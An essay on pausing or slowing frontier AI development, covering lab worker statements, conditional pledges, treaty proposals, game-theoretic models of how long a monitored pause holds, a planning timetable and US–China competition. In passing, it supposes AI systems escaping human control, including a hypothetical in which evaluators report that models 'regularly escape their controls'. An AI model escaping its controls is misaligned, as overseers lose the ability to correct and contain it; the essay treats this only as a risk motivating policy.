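In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

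This resembles buying a real option. Suppose the tools cost 2, and there is a 20 per cent chance that AI becomes dangerous enough to need a slowdown, in which case a successful one would be worth 100. If the tools raise the chance that a slowdown works from 10 to 40 per cent, they are worth 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6, which is more than they cost, even though they will probably never be used for their main purpose.

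Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly finds it unclear how severe the risks are, but concludes that some preparation is warranted, partly because without it a public backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

The comparison with options is limited because the holder of a share option can use it alone, but no single company or government can slow all frontier AI development. The tools therefore need to come with an agreement about when to use them, which the statement doesn't propose. Also, if the tools take two years to build and the danger becomes clear only a year in advance, a government that waits for proof before building them will be too late.

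Anthropic had been more specific in June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It also said it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that the reception fell short of Anthropic's hopes, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the company had understated the barriers to control.

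Anthropic's statement resembles an assurance contract but is much looser. "Expecting" to slow down is weaker than promising to, and an enforceable pledge would have to specify how many others must slow down, by how much, and who checks.

These details matter because conditional pledges can fail together. Suppose three of five companies will each slow down if at least three others do, the fourth only if all four others do, and the fifth only if Chinese developers do. If the Chinese developers refuse, the fifth company stays out, so the fourth does too. Each of the remaining three then has only two others willing to join it, and nobody slows down. If the fourth company had required only three others, four of the five would have slowed down. Someone all the companies trust should therefore collect their conditions privately and look for the one that blocks the rest.

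A pledge can also depend on how dangerous a model is, rather than on what others do. OpenAI has promised to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of its own safety policy, until it can build better controls. According to Nolan, several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have met that threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed it. A company that judges for itself whether its threshold has been met can always avoid pausing by deciding that it hasn't.

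### Three designs for a treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which governments would regulate every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Their AI safety institutes would set that amount and test the models during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that development paused.

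This lets governments that disagree about the danger sign the same agreement. A government that thinks AI is safe can sign because it expects the institutes never to order a pause, while another can sign because it expects them to order one soon. Lindblom similarly describes liberals and conservatives agreeing on old-age insurance for different reasons.

The disagreement may return once the test results are in, because nobody yet knows how to prove a model's safety. Britain's institute has said its evaluations can't certify that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Righetti's suggestion to work backwards from evidence that would persuade almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Governments could agree on such tests, and on what result would trigger a pause, before any model is close to failing.

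They would also have to agree on how much computation should bring a model under the treaty. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set this threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a 10,000-fold range. Negotiators can choose the threshold but not the point at which AI becomes dangerous, and the wide range shows how little anyone knows about where that point is.

The full treaty would need both the United States and China, but several parts would not: security audits of developers, rules requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, and a duty to report incidents. Scholefield and colleagues think incident reports are especially important because people may support strict measures only after they see concrete harm.

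*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to chips to bring countries into an international system of AI regulation. Governments would first regulate their own developers, for example by requiring risk assessments before large training runs. An international agency would then certify each country's rules, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. The chip controls would also grow in phases, starting with a registry of individual chips, then adding random audits and later security features built into the hardware.

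This is plausible because, for many steps in the supply chain, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. By comparison, the nuclear goods that governments control for similar reasons each have between six and 59 manufacturers. But losing access to imports is a much weaker threat to China, which makes its own AI chips, and no threat to the United States, whose companies design the best ones. Belfield also proposes a joint American and allied AI project, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases. He writes that building the institutions "may take years or decades".

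*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty in which the United States and China form the first governing council, and the agreement then expands to as many countries as possible. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence, or AI far smarter than people, likely to cause human extinction.

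The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Groups of more than 16 leading AI chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in monitored facilities. People could keep using existing models. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against their AI facilities.

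The draft also restricts research, because better methods would undermine a limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years developers could match a banned run of 10²⁴ calculations with fewer than 10²², the level below which they need no approval.

Starting with the United States and China, which hold most of the computing power, gets much closer to the threshold than starting with willing allies, but it puts the hardest negotiation first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for the full agreement, and suggest that the two countries begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a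 joint pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. The two countries would still have to bring in others, but would have more time to do it.

### How long a pause could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because it initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader's work and has less left to learn as the gap closes.

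If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But the country behind might resume in secret, and the leader must discover this and restart before it loses its lead. If the secret programme begins at the start of the pause, the leader has twelve months to do so. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner and leaves the leader less time to respond.

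The rest of the model asks whether each side would pay for enough monitoring. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other side doesn't find out in time, and otherwise 1, because the race resumes. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which means that p must be at least 32 per cent. Detection is a matter of luck and effort. With monitoring of intensity m, the chance of detecting a secret programme within w months is

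1 − e^(−mw)

so a 32 per cent chance requires mw to be at least 0.383. Each country pays 27m for monitoring and gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will accept an m of up to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383 × 27/1.5, which is 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Monitoring cost to each country | What remains of the gain of 1.5 |
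|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

After 18.9 months of the pause, the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. From then on, the countries would do better to race than to pay for the monitoring.

The 18.9-month figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and took the lag and catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that the follower always has twelve months to respond if the leader cheats, that every report of cheating is true, and that a country can restart immediately.

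Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way:

| Change | Last month at which the pause is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never worth it |
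| Both sides also carry out the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |

Negotiators can influence several of these. Cheaper inspections help most, and an agreement that slowed the installation of new chips would also give them more time. Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause more valuable to both sides.

A 32 per cent chance of detection is also a low standard. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Governments that fear a disaster will probably want better odds. In this example, though, cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2 at the start of the pause, far more than the 1.5 it gains.

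Greater danger doesn't necessarily make the agreement stronger. Gan's payoffs assume that a race brings a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, but in the scenario behind his model the figure is 80 per cent. At that level of risk, a country that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but the pause's benefits outweigh its drawbacks only until month 10.4.

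Gan's results raise the question of whether the first review in the MIRI draft, which aims at a halt that could last for decades, would come too late. The first review conference would take place three years after the treaty took effect, almost twice the length of the pause in Gan's main example. The draft does let technical officials change detailed rules sooner, and MIRI says the three years may need to be shorter. A planner could also write the tightening into the treaty from the start, with inspections that become more frequent every six months.

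### When a pause serves a government's own interest

Gan assumes that both governments prefer a joint pause to a race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when that is true. In their model, two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk that the winner loses control of its AI, which costs both countries C. A country whose rival has paused should pause too if

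C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1

Here W is how much the loser gives up, from 0 to 1. P is the country's chance of winning if both make the same choice, s is the chance that racing ends safely (85 per cent), and B measures how much racing speeds a country up.

The formula gives a C of about 1.6 for two equal countries when the winner takes everything and B is 1.5, the value used in the paper's main chart. Both countries race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A companion formula shows that C must reach about 8.9 before a country should pause even while its rival races.

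Between those two figures, a country should do whatever it expects the other to do. Two governments that would both prefer to pause can then end up racing because neither trusts the other. In this range, inspections and reliable information could be enough to change the outcome without any penalty or payment, but below 1.6 they would not be enough.

A clear lead makes a joint pause harder to reach in this model. If one country would win 90 per cent of the time, the weaker one should join a pause only when C is at least 3.7, because it has less to lose by taking risks. The stronger one would pause at much lower values. Gan's model gives nearly the opposite result, because rivals with similar computing power have less time to catch each other cheating. The rivals most willing to agree to a pause may therefore be the least able to police it.

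Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, expert statements and the creation of national safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how any government weighs the danger against the value of winning. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's model covers only two countries that each choose once, and it assumes that a pause removes all the risk. The team expects that adding countries would make a moratorium less attractive.

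Early steps can change C as well as trust. If evaluators inside companies report that models regularly escape their controls, governments may raise their estimate of the danger. Reassuring reports could lower that estimate, and a planner who wants a limit has to accept that possibility.

### A timetable with overlapping steps

The following timetable shows how these time constraints affect a plan. It assumes governments have 30 months before AI becomes too capable for a limit to help. That window and all the durations in the timetable are illustrative.

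| Step | Assumed duration | Months if each step waits for the last | Months if steps overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators start work in all leading American companies | 6 months | 0–6 | 0–6 |
| Democracies agree on common rules | 12 months | 6–18 | 0–12 |
| Engineers test ways to count chips and inspect data centres | 18 months | 18–36 | 0–18 |
| The United States and China negotiate a limit | 12 months | 36–48 | 6–18 |
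| Both countries install equipment and train inspectors | 9 months | 48–57 | 18–27 |

If the steps overlap, the limit starts after 27 months, three months before the window closes. Taking one step at a time means each can draw on what people learned from the one before, but it takes 57 months and misses the window by more than two years.

Most of the waiting in the slower plan is unnecessary. Engineers can test inspection methods in their own country's data centres without a treaty. Negotiators can begin after six months, once the evaluators have something to report, and settle the details when the tests are finished. Only installation has to wait until both the tests and the negotiations are finished.

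The inspection tests and the installation together take 27 months, so they determine the finishing date. If the tests start four months late, the limit comes into force in month 31 and misses the window, whereas a four-month delay in the democracies' common rules delays nothing else. A planner should therefore fund the inspection tests first, although evaluators and company rules attract more attention.

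If the window is only 24 months, the overlapping plan is three months too long. The two governments could order equipment and train inspectors while they are still negotiating. If this cut installation from nine months to five, they would finish in month 23. If the talks failed, they would have wasted some of the money spent on these preparations.

The United States could also temporarily limit its own companies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could already require them to slow down, with almost no preparation. It recommends starting with the simplest measure, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. This could extend the window by at most the time the closest foreign developer needs to catch up. But a pause would use up the lead that makes American restraint less risky, so it would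 be best to save it until the talks are close to success.

If Amodei's worst fear is right and there are only twelve months to act, no version of this plan would produce an international limit in time. By then, the evaluators would be at work and the democracies would have just finished their common rules. Those two steps would still help, which is partly why they are worth taking first.

Planning also has to continue after the limit takes effect. If the limit lasts 18.9 months, as in Gan's main example, and engineers need 18 months to develop cheaper monitoring, they have to start within the first month.

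### Who would write the limits

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a handful of powerful companies in one country agree on how fast the technology should advance. He particularly criticized exempting them from competition law. Huamani and Chan also quote Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who warned that until companies settle and publish their commitments, outside audits remain "company-controlled".

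The companies have an interest in a limit on progress because it could protect their position against newer competitors, much as regional trade deals can protect established car makers. They could also choose friendly evaluators, or end an evaluator's access after a critical report.

Part of Amodei's reply is in his November essay, where he asks Congress to legislate. Altman has said that companies don't need to wait for an exemption from competition law before working on safety. The companies also have information that regulators need, so it would be hard to write sensible rules without them. These replies support letting the companies advise on the rules, but not letting them set the limit. Public bodies could choose the evaluators, as Scholefield and colleagues propose for the most sensitive tests, and smaller developers such as Cohere could help draft the standards.

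### Whether companies could slow down on their own

Huamani and Chan note that AI company leaders who think development is too fast could in theory slow it down at any time. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had led OpenAI to pause its training. But Anthropic and OpenAI have strong financial reasons not to go further, since both have been preparing to sell shares to the public.

The usual view is that one company's restraint achieves little. If a leader with a two-month lead stops, it delays the frontier by about two months and then loses its customers. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" for this reason. Amodei hopes that careful companies will attract better staff and so push others to copy them. This could spread cheap safety practices but is less likely to work for a costly slowdown.

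The answer doesn't excuse companies from taking measures that are useful even if no other company takes them. A company doesn't need its rivals' consent to admit evaluators, improve its security, report incidents or publish the exact conditions under which it would slow down. If a company puts off these steps until there is an agreement, outsiders have good reason to doubt that it would keep the agreement.

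### Competition with China

The most common objection to any American limit is that China would take the lead. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, called the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. The Trump administration has also resisted measures that might cause the United States to lose its advantage.

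A mutual limit wouldn't make either country lose ground, but it might keep China behind the United States. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept permanent second place, and concludes that the United States must be ready to throttle trade to get a deal. In Gan's model, such a threat could help by making a race less attractive to China. But a strong American position also has a drawback. If the leader would have 55 per cent of the control after a race instead of half, the follower gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to cheat. The pause then stops being worthwhile after 10.8 months instead of 18.9.

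Amodei wants to keep American export controls on chips while seeking an agreement. The controls slow China's research, which gives the United States more time to respond to cheating. They also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and the more it succeeds, the less leverage the United States has. Washington could instead promise to relax some controls in return for inspections, and restore them if China broke the agreement.

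The two governments can begin with the less demanding steps without trusting each other. Before the two countries held talks in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged them to discuss the loss of control over AI and ways to moderate the speed of development, though it said not to expect a treaty. The hotline that followed covers only incidents. A joint test of inspection methods at one data centre in each country would be a natural next step, because it would start the longest part of the timetable without committing either side to a limit.
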